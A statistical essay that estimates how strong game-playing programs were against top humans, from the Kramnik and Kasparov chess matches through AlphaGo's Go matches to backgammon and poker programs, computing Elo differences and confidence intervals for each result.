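Game 7 showed that the slow method was not reliable. The position was closed and Fritz had made several useless moves, but according to ChessBase's *News flash* (2002), Fritz freed its game with a pawn advance on move 24, before Kramnik's attack was ready. Kramnik settled for a draw and also drew game 8. He scored 3-1 in the first half of the match and 1-3 in the second. If nothing had changed between the halves, the chance of a swing that large in either direction would have been about 8%.

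Kasparov played sharp lines against Deep Junior instead of the evasive openings he had used in 1997. *Kasparov* (2003), a game-by-game account of the match, says he won the first game with a pawn advance he and his trainer had prepared. He missed a win in game 2. In game 3 he was short of time, passed up a forced draw and lost. In game 5 Deep Junior sacrificed a bishop on move 10 to expose Kasparov's king, and Kasparov quickly forced a draw by repetition.

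In the last game, Kasparov offered a draw and Deep Junior's programmers declined. A few moves later they offered one and he accepted, as the commentators were starting to predict that he could win. In FIDE's *Garry Kasparov Post Match Press Conference* (2003), he says that he would have played on against any human, but that his risk of blundering grew with every move while the program would never make a big mistake.

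Kasparov blundered in game 2 against X3D Fritz when he moved the wrong rook in time trouble. His win in game 3 is probably the purest example of anti-computer chess from these matches. Mueller (2003), in *Kasparov,G (2830)*, thought Black's seventh move might already have lost the game, because it left the position closed. Black's only plan was to advance the kingside pawns, which Fritz never did. According to ChessBase, Fritz's evaluation still put White only about a pawn and a half ahead when its operators resigned on move 45.

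Harding suspected that the seventh move came from the opening book that Fritz's team had prepared, and that the program would have chosen a different move if it had calculated for itself. He thought such crushing wins were rare and usually depended on an opening mistake that the programmers would remove from the next version. On that view, nobody could count on repeating an anti-computer win, so the approach was not quite an exploit.

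While Kasparov was playing Deep Junior, Evgeny Bareev, the world number eight, was playing a four-game match against the program Hiarcs. ChessBase (2003) reported that the first two games were draws.

### Pooling the 18 games

The three matches add up to 9-9, with eight decisive games and ten draws. The standard error of the average score is 0.079, so the 95% interval for the expected score is 0.346 to 0.654, or a rating difference of up to about 110 Elo in either direction. The more cautious coin-flip method gives about 125 Elo.

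Pooling assumes that the rating gap was the same in every game. This is plausible for the human players, since Kramnik was rated 2807 and Kasparov between 2830 and 2840. The programs are harder to compare. Fritz and Junior tied a 24-game qualifying match in 2001, which suggests similar strength but allows a gap of about 100 points either way, and both had changed since then. The level scores do not show whether the rating gap was the same, because each match on its own is compatible with a gap of more than 170 points.

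The scores are also suspiciously even. Two equal players who draw half their games would tie an eight-game match 20% of the time, a six-game match 23% of the time and a four-game match 27% of the time. They would tie all three about once in 80 tries. This may be a coincidence that only looks striking in hindsight, but a partial explanation is that each match was level before its last game, and in at least two of them the players had reasons to accept a draw. Kasparov said he mainly wanted not to lose the last game against Deep Junior, and Harding thought Kramnik had settled for a tied match by game 7. Such draws contain less information than the formula assumes. Leaving out the three final games widens the interval to about ±135.

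Human operators resigned for the programs and usually decided on draws. Shay Bushinsky, one of Deep Junior's programmers, defended the practice by saying that a program left to itself would almost never accept a draw. The 9-9 score therefore reflects the operators' judgement as well as the programs' play.

### What access was worth

Kramnik's terms in Bahrain were far better than Kasparov's had been in 1997. According to Mail & Guardian's *Do not pass Go* (2002), Fritz's programmer had to freeze the code several months before the match, and Kramnik received a copy to practise with. He could also train on the same eight-processor hardware Fritz would use. If a game reached move 56, he could adjourn overnight and analyse the position with Fritz.

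Chessprogramming Wiki confirms that Kramnik had exactly the frozen version, and adds that Fritz's team could still change its opening-book preferences. This may have mattered, because a program with a fixed search and formula can still avoid positions it handles badly if its team chooses different openings. Fritz started keeping the queens on only after Kramnik had gone two points ahead. The adjournment rule probably mattered less, since game 2 was the only decisive game long enough for Kramnik to use it, and he won that game on move 57.

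It isn't clear how much Kramnik practised. Friedel (2021), whose company ChessBase publishes Fritz, recalls that Kramnik trained against the program for a week in the German town of Weiskirchen. Any practice at home was in addition to that week.

The access complicates the pooled estimate, since Kasparov had asked for none of Kramnik's advantages in the match with Deep Junior. Its real value is unknown, but suppose it was worth 100 Elo in Bahrain and Kasparov had nothing comparable in either of his matches. The eight Bahrain games would then understate the program's strength by 100 points, and over all 18 games the programs would have been about 44 points ahead, on average, of a champion without such access.

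Kramnik had months of access to Fritz. These terms looked unfair as a test of how Fritz would do against a champion meeting it for the first time, but they were much better than the 1997 terms for finding out whether a strong player could learn to beat it. Kramnik won two of the eight games and did not win the match.

### The machines pull ahead

| Event | Programs' score | Elo difference | Rough 95% interval |
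|---|---|---|---|
| Bilbao, 2004 | 8.5-3.5 | +154 | +19 to +362 |
| Hydra and Adams, 2005 | 5.5-0.5 | +417 | +15 to over +1000 |
| Bilbao, 2005 | 8-4 | +120 | -7 to +292 |
| Deep Fritz and Kramnik, 2006 | 4-2 | +120 | -108 to +383 |

In October 2004 three programs, Hydra, Fritz and Deep Junior, played a team match in Bilbao against Ruslan Ponomariov, Veselin Topalov and the 14-year-old Sergey Karjakin. The programs won six games and lost one, to Karjakin, the lowest-rated of the three humans. Fritz ran on a notebook computer and scored 3.5 out of 4, the same as Hydra on its special hardware.

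Much of the difference between this decisive result and the draws of 2002 and 2003 comes from weaker opposition, as the human team's average rating was 2681. Adding the 154 points for the programs' winning score gives them a performance rating of 2835, close to the 2820 or so implied by the drawn matches against Kramnik and Kasparov.

Hydra's win over Michael Adams in London in June 2005 is harder to attribute to chance. Adams, then the world number seven with a rating of 2741, drew one game and lost five. If the two had been equal, Hydra would have had at most a 2% chance of scoring 5.5 or more, whatever the draw rate. On the usual assumption that the games were independent, the match establishes that Hydra was stronger than Adams. A lower limit on its advantage, with no assumption about the draw rate, is 15 Elo points. That limit puts Hydra at only 2756, well below Kramnik's rating in Bahrain,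 so the match does not establish that it was stronger than every human player. However, the best estimate of its rating is 3158, and most of the interval lies above any human's rating.

ChessBase's *adams vs hydra the execution continues* gives Hydra's speed as 200 million positions a second on 32 processors with special chess hardware. By the earlier arithmetic, that speed lets Hydra search little more than two half-moves deeper than Fritz did in Bahrain, so speed alone probably does not explain the result. Adams gave a more practical explanation in the interview *'Hydra is the Kasparov of computers'* (Arghandewal, 2005). He said that a program on a laptop might lose the thread completely in a closed position, but machines like Hydra did not make really big mistakes there. He also found that Hydra's opening preparation kept him away from the positions he wanted.

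Adams had little chance to look for weaknesses in Hydra. He signed the contract a month before the match, prepared intensively for about a week with the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, and had 20 published Hydra games to study, while Hydra's team had about 2,000 of his. Chess Scotland (2005) noted that he did not play in an anti-computer style. Adams doubted that better preparation would have changed much and guessed that he might have lost 5-1 instead. He also said that one match could not give conclusive proof. Princeton CITP's *Chess Computer Crushes Elite Human Player* was less cautious, saying it was "time to admit that computers play better chess than people."

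The programs won again in Bilbao in November 2005, against Ponomariov and two other former FIDE champions, Alexander Khalifman and Rustam Kasimdzhanov. They scored five wins, six draws and one loss. Ponomariov's win over Fritz on 21 November is the last known human win over a top program under normal tournament conditions.

Kramnik played Deep Fritz again in Bonn a year later. He received a copy of the program in mid-October, about six weeks before the match, though the final version had an updated opening book. Apart from limited changes to that book, the program stayed the same throughout. He could also see Fritz's display while it was playing moves from the book. He aimed for slow, positional play in the first five games, drawing four and losing game 2, and then lost game 6.

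The interval for the 2006 match is wide. If the two sides were equal and drew half their games, the machine would still score at least four points out of six 19% of the time. Kramnik's two matches do not by themselves establish that Fritz had improved, because the difference between scoring half the points in 2002 and two-thirds in 2006 would arise by chance about 30% of the time. But Kramnik won no games in Bonn with the method that had won him two in Bahrain, and no world champion has played a major match against a computer on level terms since.

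### The mate in one

Kramnik lost game 2 in Bonn from an even position because he overlooked that Deep Fritz was threatening checkmate on its next move. Grandmaster Susan Polgar called the mistake the "blunder of the century".

If that game had ended in a draw, the score would have been 3.5-2.5 and the estimated difference +58 instead of +120. Even +58 may overstate the machine's advantage, because Kramnik was a point behind when he chose the aggressive Sicilian Defence in the last game and might have played something safer in a level match.

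The argument for discounting the blunder is that a champion almost never misses a mate in one. Turning a draw into a loss once every six games lowers a player's estimated strength by about 58 Elo, but doing so once every 200 games lowers it by less than two. Using the raw match score to estimate strength assumes that such a rare mistake happens in every match of this length.

Yet blunders in a broader sense were not rare in these matches. Kramnik and Kasparov played 24 games against computers between 2002 and 2006 and lost playable positions through gross errors in four of them: Kramnik in game 5 in Bahrain and game 2 in Bonn, and Kasparov once against each of his opponents. That is one game in six, although with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 37%. Their ratings already reflected their blunders against humans, but playing a machine added strain because, as Harding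 observed, the program never let up and never blundered in return. Such errors are therefore part of what the match measured, even if this particular one was extraordinary. Anyone who excludes it should also consider excluding Fritz's bishop retreat in Bahrain, which ChessBase itself called a terrible blunder in its report.

The blunder affects the estimate much less when the later matches are combined. From Bilbao in 2004 to Bonn in 2006, the programs scored 26 points out of 36, which implies an advantage of 166 Elo over opponents who were mostly weaker than Kramnik. Humans won two of those games. Counting the game that ended with the mate in one as a draw lowers the estimate to 154.

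## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016

Go programs caught up with the best humans about ten years after chess programs did. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimated that a typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. They also said that Go positions are hard to evaluate, so the methods behind Deep Blue and Fritz did not transfer to Go.

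Handicap stones give a rough measure of computer Go's progress before 2015. The weaker player places them on the board before the game to offset the difference in strength. Diamond's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016) recounts that the program MoGo beat a professional with nine handicap stones in 2008 and that Crazy Stone did so with four in 2013. In October 2015 Zen, another leading program, lost 3-1 to a German amateur without a handicap.

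That same month AlphaGo, a program by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, beat the professional Fan Hui 5-0. In March 2016 a newer version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4-1.

### The games against Fan Hui

Fan was the European champion, but only a 2-dan professional on a scale that runs to 9, and one ranking had him 633rd in the world. He and AlphaGo played ten games in five days. According to the referee's report in Diamond's insert, each player had an hour plus overtime in the morning games and only 30-second overtime periods in the afternoon games. AlphaGo won all five morning games, the ones DeepMind published. A University of Alberta course page gives the afternoon score as 3-2.

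A 5-0 sweep, such as the morning games, does not by itself establish that the winner was the stronger player. The score over all ten games was 8-2, which implies a lead of 241 Elo, with an exact 95% interval of -39 to +635. A rating 241 points above Fan's was still far below Lee's.

Most forecasters therefore expected Lee to win. In a poll on a Go forum, 80 of 113 voters picked him, 23 picked AlphaGo and 10 thought it too close to call. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had denied in 1997 that Deep Blue was better than the best human, also backed Lee, comparing AlphaGo to a child prodigy that lacked experience. The Korean professional Hajin Lee, who commented on the games for Diamond's insert, thought AlphaGo was stronger than Fan but doubted that it was ready for the world's top players. Lee Sedol predicted that he would win by a landslide.

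These forecasts may have been right about the October program, but Lee played a version that DeepMind had improved over the next five months. The new version had larger neural networks, trained for longer, and learned to evaluate positions from AlphaGo's own games. On the rating scale that DeepMind published later, it was 595 points stronger than the October version, which was about 450 points below Lee. A program that weak would win four or more of five games against him about once in 10,000 matches, so the result in Seoul rules out an AlphaGo that had not improved since October.

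AlphaGo's style also hid some of its strength. Diamond noticed that it played conservatively when well ahead, so its quiet moves against Fan did not show how well it would play under pressure. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, forum member Uberdude (2016) had expected Lee to win 5-0 or 4-1, but was very uncertain because he could not tell how much the program had improved since October.

### Conditions and the first three games

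Lee had about six weeks to study AlphaGo's published games. Aja Huang, one of its programmers, released them in January 2016 when he announced the match as a test of whether a program was now "stronger than any human". Lee had more to study than Kasparov had received before his rematch with Deep Blue, but much less than Kramnik, who had a copy of Fritz. The games came from an obsolete version of AlphaGo, and DeepMind had not released any version that Lee could practise against. DeepMind had not trained AlphaGo specifically to play Lee either. It had trained the program first on about 160,000 games by strong amateurs on an internet server, and then on games the program played against itself.

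Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) sets out the match conditions. Each player had two hours, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. White received 7.5 points of komi, the compensation for moving second, and the half point ruled out draws. The players were to complete all five games whatever the score.

| Game | Date in March | Black | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Lee | AlphaGo | 186 |
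| 2 | 10 | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 | Lee | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 | AlphaGo | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 | Lee | AlphaGo | 280 |

AlphaGo started a fight early in game 1, playing much more aggressively than it had against Fan. Lee later said he had underestimated it. Lee played more safely in game 2, where AlphaGo surprised observers with its 37th move, a shoulder hit, which is a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, explaining that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and some professionals watching wondered whether the operator had misplaced the stone.

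Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who commented on the match, thought Lee may have avoided his usual style in the first two games to look for weaknesses in AlphaGo. In game 3 Lee returned to that style, attacking from the start and then provoking a complicated fight over repeated captures. AlphaGo handled both and won its third game in a row, which was enough to win the five-game match.

### Move 78

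Lee had White in game 4, and the first 11 moves repeated game 2. He took territory along the edges while AlphaGo built up a large area in the centre, which he then had to break into. Commentators thought he was losing until, on move 78, he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones near the middle. Gu Li, another top professional, called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it.

AlphaGo had not foreseen it either. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) reports an explanation from DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that the program had given a vanishingly small probability to Lee playing there. The design of its search shows why this mattered. A neural network called the policy network first gave every legal move a prior probability. The search then explored possible continuations thousands of times, each time choosing the move with the highest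 sum of its average result so far and a bonus. As Silver, Huang and colleagues describe it, the bonus was proportional to

P/(1 + N),

where P is the move's prior probability and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. If one move has a thousandth of another's prior, it starts with a thousandth of the bonus, and the search may hardly look at it. AlphaGo had therefore probably done little work on its reply before Lee's stone was on the board.

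AlphaGo replied badly on move 79, when it still estimated its chance of winning at 70%. Its estimate collapsed only at move 87, and it then made a series of very bad moves. The commentator David Ormerod considered them typical of programs that search the way AlphaGo does. Such a program chooses the move that seems most likely to win, and when it is behind, that may seem to be a move that works only if the opponent misses an obvious answer. Lee did not miss the answers, and AlphaGo lost more points. The Go website Go4Go found this "immature" reaction more puzzling than the original oversight.

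The loss showed that a champion could reach positions that AlphaGo misjudged. But Lee had no method for reaching them again, so move 78 was not an exploit like those amateurs later found in other Go programs. Hassabis said the team would investigate AlphaGo's mistakes after returning to London.

The rules called for a random choice of colours in game 5. Lee asked for Black because he had just won with White and thought a win with Black would be worth more. Hassabis agreed. Lee also believed AlphaGo was stronger with White, so he was knowingly making the game harder for himself. His choice hardly affects the estimate of AlphaGo's strength, because even a 100 Elo disadvantage in that game would average only 20 Elo over the five-game match. AlphaGo lost about five points through an early mistake in the bottom right corner but gradually recovered. Lee resigned when he was about 2.5 points behind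 and only half-point moves remained.

After game 4, the Korean commentator Song Taegon thought Lee was learning to read AlphaGo. The results are weak evidence of this, because if nothing had changed during the match, Lee's one win would still have had a 40% chance of coming in the last two games.

### What 4-1 implies

AlphaGo won four of the five games, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(4/1), or +241 Elo. The exact 95% interval runs from -161 to +918. At the lower end Lee would win 72% of games, and at the upper end he would win about one in 200. A player as strong as Lee would win at least four of five games against him 19% of the time (6 of the 32 equally likely sequences of results).

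With a uniform prior on AlphaGo's expected score, the probability that it was stronger than Lee is 0.89. Its average expected score after the update is 5/7, which corresponds to an advantage of 159 Elo points.

A forecaster who expected Lee to win 4-1 started from a rating difference of -241 points. With a prior standard deviation of 200 points, to allow for AlphaGo's unknown improvement since October, the updating formula gives a difference of +39 and a 63% chance that AlphaGo was stronger. With a standard deviation of 100 points, it gives -110 and a chance of about 10%. The wider prior is more reasonable, because DeepMind was still improving the program and the October games did not justify the confidence of the narrower one.

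### Was the match conclusive?

Simon, a member of a mailing list for Go programmers, reported that a colleague had suggested Lee might have won 4-1 in a different week. Simon accepted that the score was not statistically significant but believed, like others on the list, that AlphaGo was the better player. He asked for arguments against his colleague's view.

Under a uniform prior, Lee would have had about a 7% chance of winning at least four games of a five-game rematch with AlphaGo, and about a 20% chance of winning the match.

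Simon argued correctly that Go is nothing like a coin toss, because each game depends on hundreds of decisions, but this does not make five results more informative. The statistical model is used only to estimate the share of games one player wins against the other, and that estimate does not depend on luck deciding each game. If hundreds of decisions made the better player win almost every time, AlphaGo's loss in game 4, where a single move outweighed most of the others, would be harder to explain.

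AlphaGo's winning margins were also used to argue for its superiority, but they are weak evidence of how much stronger it was than Lee. Lee resigned all four games he lost, and he was more than ten points behind in game 2 but only 2.5 points behind in game 5. IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion Go Player* explains that AlphaGo preferred a one-point win with high probability to a 20-point win with lower probability. A narrow win could therefore come from a game that was never close, so the small margin in game 5 is not evidence against AlphaGo either.

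An expert can learn more about strength from the moves than from the results. After game 3, Ormerod and the professional An Younggil concluded that AlphaGo was stronger than any known human player. Lee called its play in game 2 nearly perfect. These opinions deserve some weight because the people who gave them had studied hundreds of moves. However, the commentators on game 2 kept changing their minds about who was ahead, while AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances rose steadily through the second half. Their difficulty in telling who was winning suggests that they could not measure the quality of the moves well. AlphaGo was not a reliable judge either, as its 70% estimate in game 4 showed. The expert opinions justify a prior more favourable to AlphaGo than the uniform one, but it is hard to say how much more favourable.

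AlphaGo's record against other programs adds almost nothing to an estimate of its strength against Lee. The single-machine version from 2015 had won 494 of 495 games against them, which puts it about 1,080 Elo above its average opponent. A chart by Google DeepMind (2017) puts Crazy Stone, one of the strongest of those opponents, at about 1,900. Even if all of them had been that strong, AlphaGo's rating would have been about 2,980, some 600 points below Lee's. The games show AlphaGo's lead over other programs, but those programs were too weak to test it at Lee's level.

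After the last game, Lee said he did not feel AlphaGo was necessarily better than him. *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (Janjevic, 2016) quotes him as saying that the program was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans".

It was also unclear whether Lee was the best human player. Go4Go argued that AlphaGo still had to play others, above all Ke Jie, who had an 8-2 record against Lee. By score alone, Ke's lead over Lee was 241 Elo, the same as AlphaGo's, and it was based on twice as many games. Janjevic reports that the Go Ratings website placed AlphaGo fourth in the world, one position above Lee. That ranking put AlphaGo in the top group of players, but behind three humans.

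### Placing AlphaGo on a human scale

DeepMind later gave AlphaGo a much more precise-looking rating. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games. DeepMind rated it in a tournament with earlier versions, with five seconds per move for each program. The earlier versions are named after their opponents, so AlphaGo Fan is the program from October 2015 and AlphaGo Lee is the one that played in Seoul.

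Games between programs can show how far apart the programs are, but not where they stand in relation to humans. They can also exaggerate the gaps. Successive versions of AlphaGo learned largely from their own play, and a new version may be especially good at punishing the habits of its predecessors without being equally good against people. The AlphaGo Zero paper calls this self-play bias and concedes that it would make the ratings unrealistically high. To correct for it, the researchers fixed the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and three older programs at the values from the 2016 paper. They then included the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation, as if the two men had taken part in the tournament. (The paper prints the rating formula with e where the usual one has 10, but it equates 200 points with a 75% chance of winning, so the scale is the familiar one.)

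The table combines the published ratings with approximate human ones from *AlphaZero paper published in journal*, a forum discussion.

| Player | Rating | Relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui | about 3,000 | |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5-0 |
| Lee Sedol | about 3,600 | |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4-1 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat professionals 60-0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89-11 |

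The rating gaps between programs are estimated from many games. AlphaGo Zero's 89-11 win over AlphaGo Master, at two hours per player, implies a lead of 363 Elo, with an interval of +254 to +490. This is close to the 327-point gap in the table, which comes from much faster games. An earlier version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100-0 under the conditions used in Seoul, which gives a lower limit of +570 Elo for its lead.

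Only ten games connect these ratings to humans. In the table, AlphaGo Lee is rated 595 points above AlphaGo Fan, and Lee Sedol about 600 above Fan Hui, so each program should have led its human opponent by about the same amount. If those gaps were exactly right, the two matches could be pooled into a 9-1 score, which implies a lead of 382 Elo with an interval of +38 to +1038. Including Fan Hui's five fast games changes the score to 12-3 and lowers the lead to 241, with an interval of +13 to +538.

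The pooled intervals lie above zero and are the best statistical evidence that AlphaGo Lee was stronger than Lee Sedol. But they depend on the 595-point gap, which self-play bias may have inflated. The researchers also used the result against Lee to calculate that gap, so pooling counts some of the evidence twice. Without pooling, AlphaGo Lee's position on the human scale depends on five games, with a standard error of about 190 points.

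This uncertainty carries over to all the later ratings. *Truth from zero* (2017), a blog post on AlphaGo Zero's successor, takes the rating of 5,185 to mean that AlphaGo Zero was over 1,500 points above the best humans. A 1,500-point lead would mean that a top player wins about one game in 5,600 against it. The lower limit from the match with Lee Sedol puts AlphaGo Lee 161 points below him. If that were correct, AlphaGo Zero's lead would shrink by 300 points, even with every gap between programs unchanged. Any remaining self-play bias would shrink it further. Nobody could check such a lead with a short match on even terms, and in 2026 Shin Jin-seo received two handicap stones when he played the program KataGo.

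### Master and Ke Jie

Most of the doubt about whether a machine could beat the best humans disappeared within 15 months of the Seoul match. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, AlphaGo Master played 60 fast games against professionals on two internet servers and won them all. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, who had been the world's top-ranked player for more than two years, 3-0 in Wuzhen, China.

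| Match | Score | Elo difference | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan and Fan Hui, morning games | 5-0 | No finite estimate | Above -15 |
| AlphaGo Fan and Fan Hui, all games | 8-2 | +241 | -39 to +635 |
| AlphaGo Lee and Lee Sedol | 4-1 | +241 | -161 to +918 |
| AlphaGo Master online | 60-0 | No finite estimate | Above +479 |
| AlphaGo Master and Ke Jie | 3-0 | No finite estimate | Above -154 |

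The online games provide nearly all the statistical evidence. They give a lower limit of about +480 Elo, which means Master would win at least 94% of such games. This limit applies to the average opponent in the series, and the sixty results may not have been fully independent. Even with a correlation of 0.1 between any two games, however, they would contain as much information as about nine independent games, and nine straight wins would put the lower limit above +100 Elo.

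The more serious reservation is that fast games might favour a machine. AlphaGo's earlier results show little sign of this, since both of its losses to Fan Hui came in the fast games. With only ten games, though, both losses would fall in the fast games by chance 22% of the time.

The Wuzhen match helped with this reservation because Ke was the strongest available opponent and the games were formal. On its own, the match would have shown very little, since an equal player would sweep three games one time in eight. Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but AlphaGo tended to play safe moves that led to narrow wins, so the margin does not show that he was close to winning. After AlphaGo's 60 straight wins online, most people would also have expected the result.

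However, Master was a different program from the one Lee had faced. Okun, reporting from Wuzhen, writes that David Silver said in a talk that Master had trained entirely on games that earlier versions played against themselves. The AlphaGo Zero paper adds that its training had started from human games. Master also used a new network design, which combined two changes that had each added about 600 Elo in tests between programs. It ran on a single machine with 4 of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee had needed 48.

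DeepMind's scale puts Master 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. Subtracting that from Master's lower limit of +479 gives AlphaGo Lee a lower limit of -640, so Master's 60 wins are consistent with AlphaGo Lee having been far weaker than the professionals Master beat. The gap between the programs would have to be below 479 points, less than half of DeepMind's figure, for the online games to rule out an AlphaGo Lee weaker than those professionals. The five games against Lee are still the best evidence of the strength of the program that played in Seoul, with some indirect support from the games against Fan.

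## Backgammon and poker: getting more evidence from each game

A rating formula can use only the five results from AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. In backgammon and poker, the weaker player can win through lucky dice or cards, but the probabilities of those dice and cards are known. Researchers can therefore estimate how much each side gained from luck and subtract that from the score, so each game provides more evidence than just who won.

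### BKG 9.8 and the dice

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board in opposite directions. A win is normally worth one point, or two if the loser has not taken any checkers off the board. Either player can offer to double the stakes during a game, and an opponent who refuses loses the current stake.

On 15 July 1979, BKG 9.8, a program by Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, 7-1 in a seven-point exhibition match in Monte Carlo for a purse of $5,000. Berliner (1980) wrote in *Computer Backgammon* that no program had beaten a world champion at any board or card game before.

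The Elo formula would turn the 7-1 score into a lead of 338 Elo, but those eight points came from only five games. The program won four of them, and the rest of its points came from doubling. The 4-1 record in games implies the same +241 Elo as AlphaGo's win over Lee, with the same wide interval. Most of that range is implausible in backgammon. Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, calls even a 60% edge "quite extreme", and 60% corresponds to only 70 Elo.

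Berliner thought that a good intermediate player would win a seven-point match against a world-class opponent about one time in three. The bookmakers in Monte Carlo gave the program similar chances, about 37.5% once their margin is removed. A player equal to Villa would win half the time, only 1.5 times as often as Berliner's intermediate player. Someone who had thought there was a 10% chance that the program was Villa's equal and a 90% chance that it was a good intermediate player should therefore have raised the 10% to 14% after it won.

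Berliner learned more from the moves than from the score. He concluded that Villa was "certainly the better player" and had made no serious errors. The program had made at least eight plays that ranged from doubtful to plainly bad, but only one came when it could do real damage. The program also wrongly accepted a double in game 3, but a lucky finish saved it from the consequences. Berliner conceded that the program had rolled somewhat better than Villa overall. Bishop, in *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ*, quotes him more bluntly as saying that "the dice favored the program".

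Villa may not have taken his opponent seriously at first, because the organisers had put the program inside a robot that rolled around the stage and bumped into things. Berliner also had trouble judging the champion's play. He ran the program on each of Villa's 80 unforced moves, and its choice differed from Villa's 29 times. Berliner judged the program's choice clearly better once and clearly worse seven times, but he thought the other 21 had to be judged by better players than himself.

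### Rollouts and TD-Gammon

By the 1990s backgammon players could judge moves more objectively with a rollout. To compare two moves, a computer sets up the position after each one and plays it to the end thousands of times with different random dice, choosing the moves for both sides. The average result estimates the position's equity, the number of points a player can expect to win from it.

Suppose one move averages +0.10 points and another +0.02. A player who picks the second has given up 0.08 points, whatever the next roll is. Adding up each side's losses over a match compares the players' skill with most of the luck removed. Each rollout needs many playouts, though, to measure such small differences. If the result of a single playout has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the average of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.013, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.08.

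Rollouts were useful for judging Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon largely by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports three series of games against leading players, and a fourth followed in 1998. The intervals below assume that the result of one game has a standard deviation of 3 points, a rough figure for games with doubling.

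| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | -13 | -0.25 | -1.08 to +0.57 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Several top players | 38 | -7 | -0.18 | -1.14 to +0.77 |
| 2.1 (1993) | Bill Robertie | 40 | -1 | -0.03 | -0.95 to +0.90 |
| 3.1 (1998) | Malcolm Davis | 100 | -8 | -0.08 | -0.67 to +0.51 |

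The intervals are too wide to establish the steady progress towards equality that the results seem to show. The best earlier commercial program lost 0.66 points per game to world-class players, and Robertie, a former world champion, estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4. All of these figures lie inside all four intervals, so the scores alone could not show that TD-Gammon was better than BKG, which had beaten Villa.

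According to rollouts of the 1993 games, TD-Gammon lost 0.163 points per game through its checker moves, compared with the best available moves, and another 0.013 through its doubling decisions. Robertie lost 0.188 on checker moves and 0.081 on doubling. By this measure the program outplayed him by 0.093 points per game, although he won the series by a point. Confirming an advantage of that size from results alone would take about 4,000 games.

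The 1998 series shows why an analysis should cover every kind of decision. Rollouts estimated that TD-Gammon lost 0.050 points per game through its checker moves and Davis lost 0.183, a difference of about 13 points over 100 games. But TD-Gammon lost 32 points in a single game after a bad decision to double. The 13-point estimate overstates TD-Gammon's advantage because it leaves out doubling errors. The dice also contributed to the 32-point loss, so the decision was not as bad as that figure suggests.

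A rollout's accuracy depends on how well the program plays out the positions. Tesauro reported that even intermediate programs ranked moves reliably in most normal positions, but were less reliable about doubling. Moves from the same position lead to similar positions, and a program tends to misjudge similar positions by similar amounts, so much of the error cancels when the moves are compared. The error does not cancel if the program plays one type of position badly and only one of the moves leads there. The rollout then penalises a player who chose that move for good reasons.

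Human players provided some independent checks on the rollouts. For 30 years experts had favoured slotting, a bold way of playing certain opening rolls, but it scored worse than the alternative in TD-Gammon's rollouts. A few players tried the alternative in tournaments and did well with it, and slotting almost disappeared. But by 2006 it had returned for one of the three rolls, so experts had been too quick to treat the rollouts as final.

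### Claudico and the luck of the cards

Researchers who tested poker programs had far more games but still struggled to reach a conclusion. They concentrated on heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each receive two private cards, share up to five public ones, and may bet everything they have. Results are usually measured in big blinds, a big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

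In 2015 four professionals played a total of 80,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a margin that professionals consider huge. Yet *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as "only on the edge of statistical significance".

In their simulations, the result of a hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds over a million hands between two copies of a poker program. If the hands against Claudico varied as much, the standard error over 80,000 hands was 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and the 95% interval extended 9 in either direction. Claudico's loss of slightly more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands was then barely significant at the 95% level and not significant at the 99% level, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the professionals had shown that they were better or the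 match was a statistical tie. This calculation is approximate because the actual spread depended on the players' styles and stack sizes.

The organisers had already removed some of the luck with duplicate dealing. They split the four professionals into pairs, and each professional received the cards that Claudico held against the other member of the pair. If Claudico wins 40 big blinds with aces against one player's kings, and that player's partner in the other room wins 30 with aces against Claudico's kings, the program's net result of +10 reflects how the two sides played the same cards.

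Duplicate dealing cancels much of the luck of the private cards, but the two games soon diverge. If one player folds early and the other stays in with the same cards, only the second player's result depends on the luck of the remaining public cards. Good poker players also vary their decisions at random so that opponents cannot predict them, and a random choice can turn out well or badly.

### How AIVAT subtracts luck

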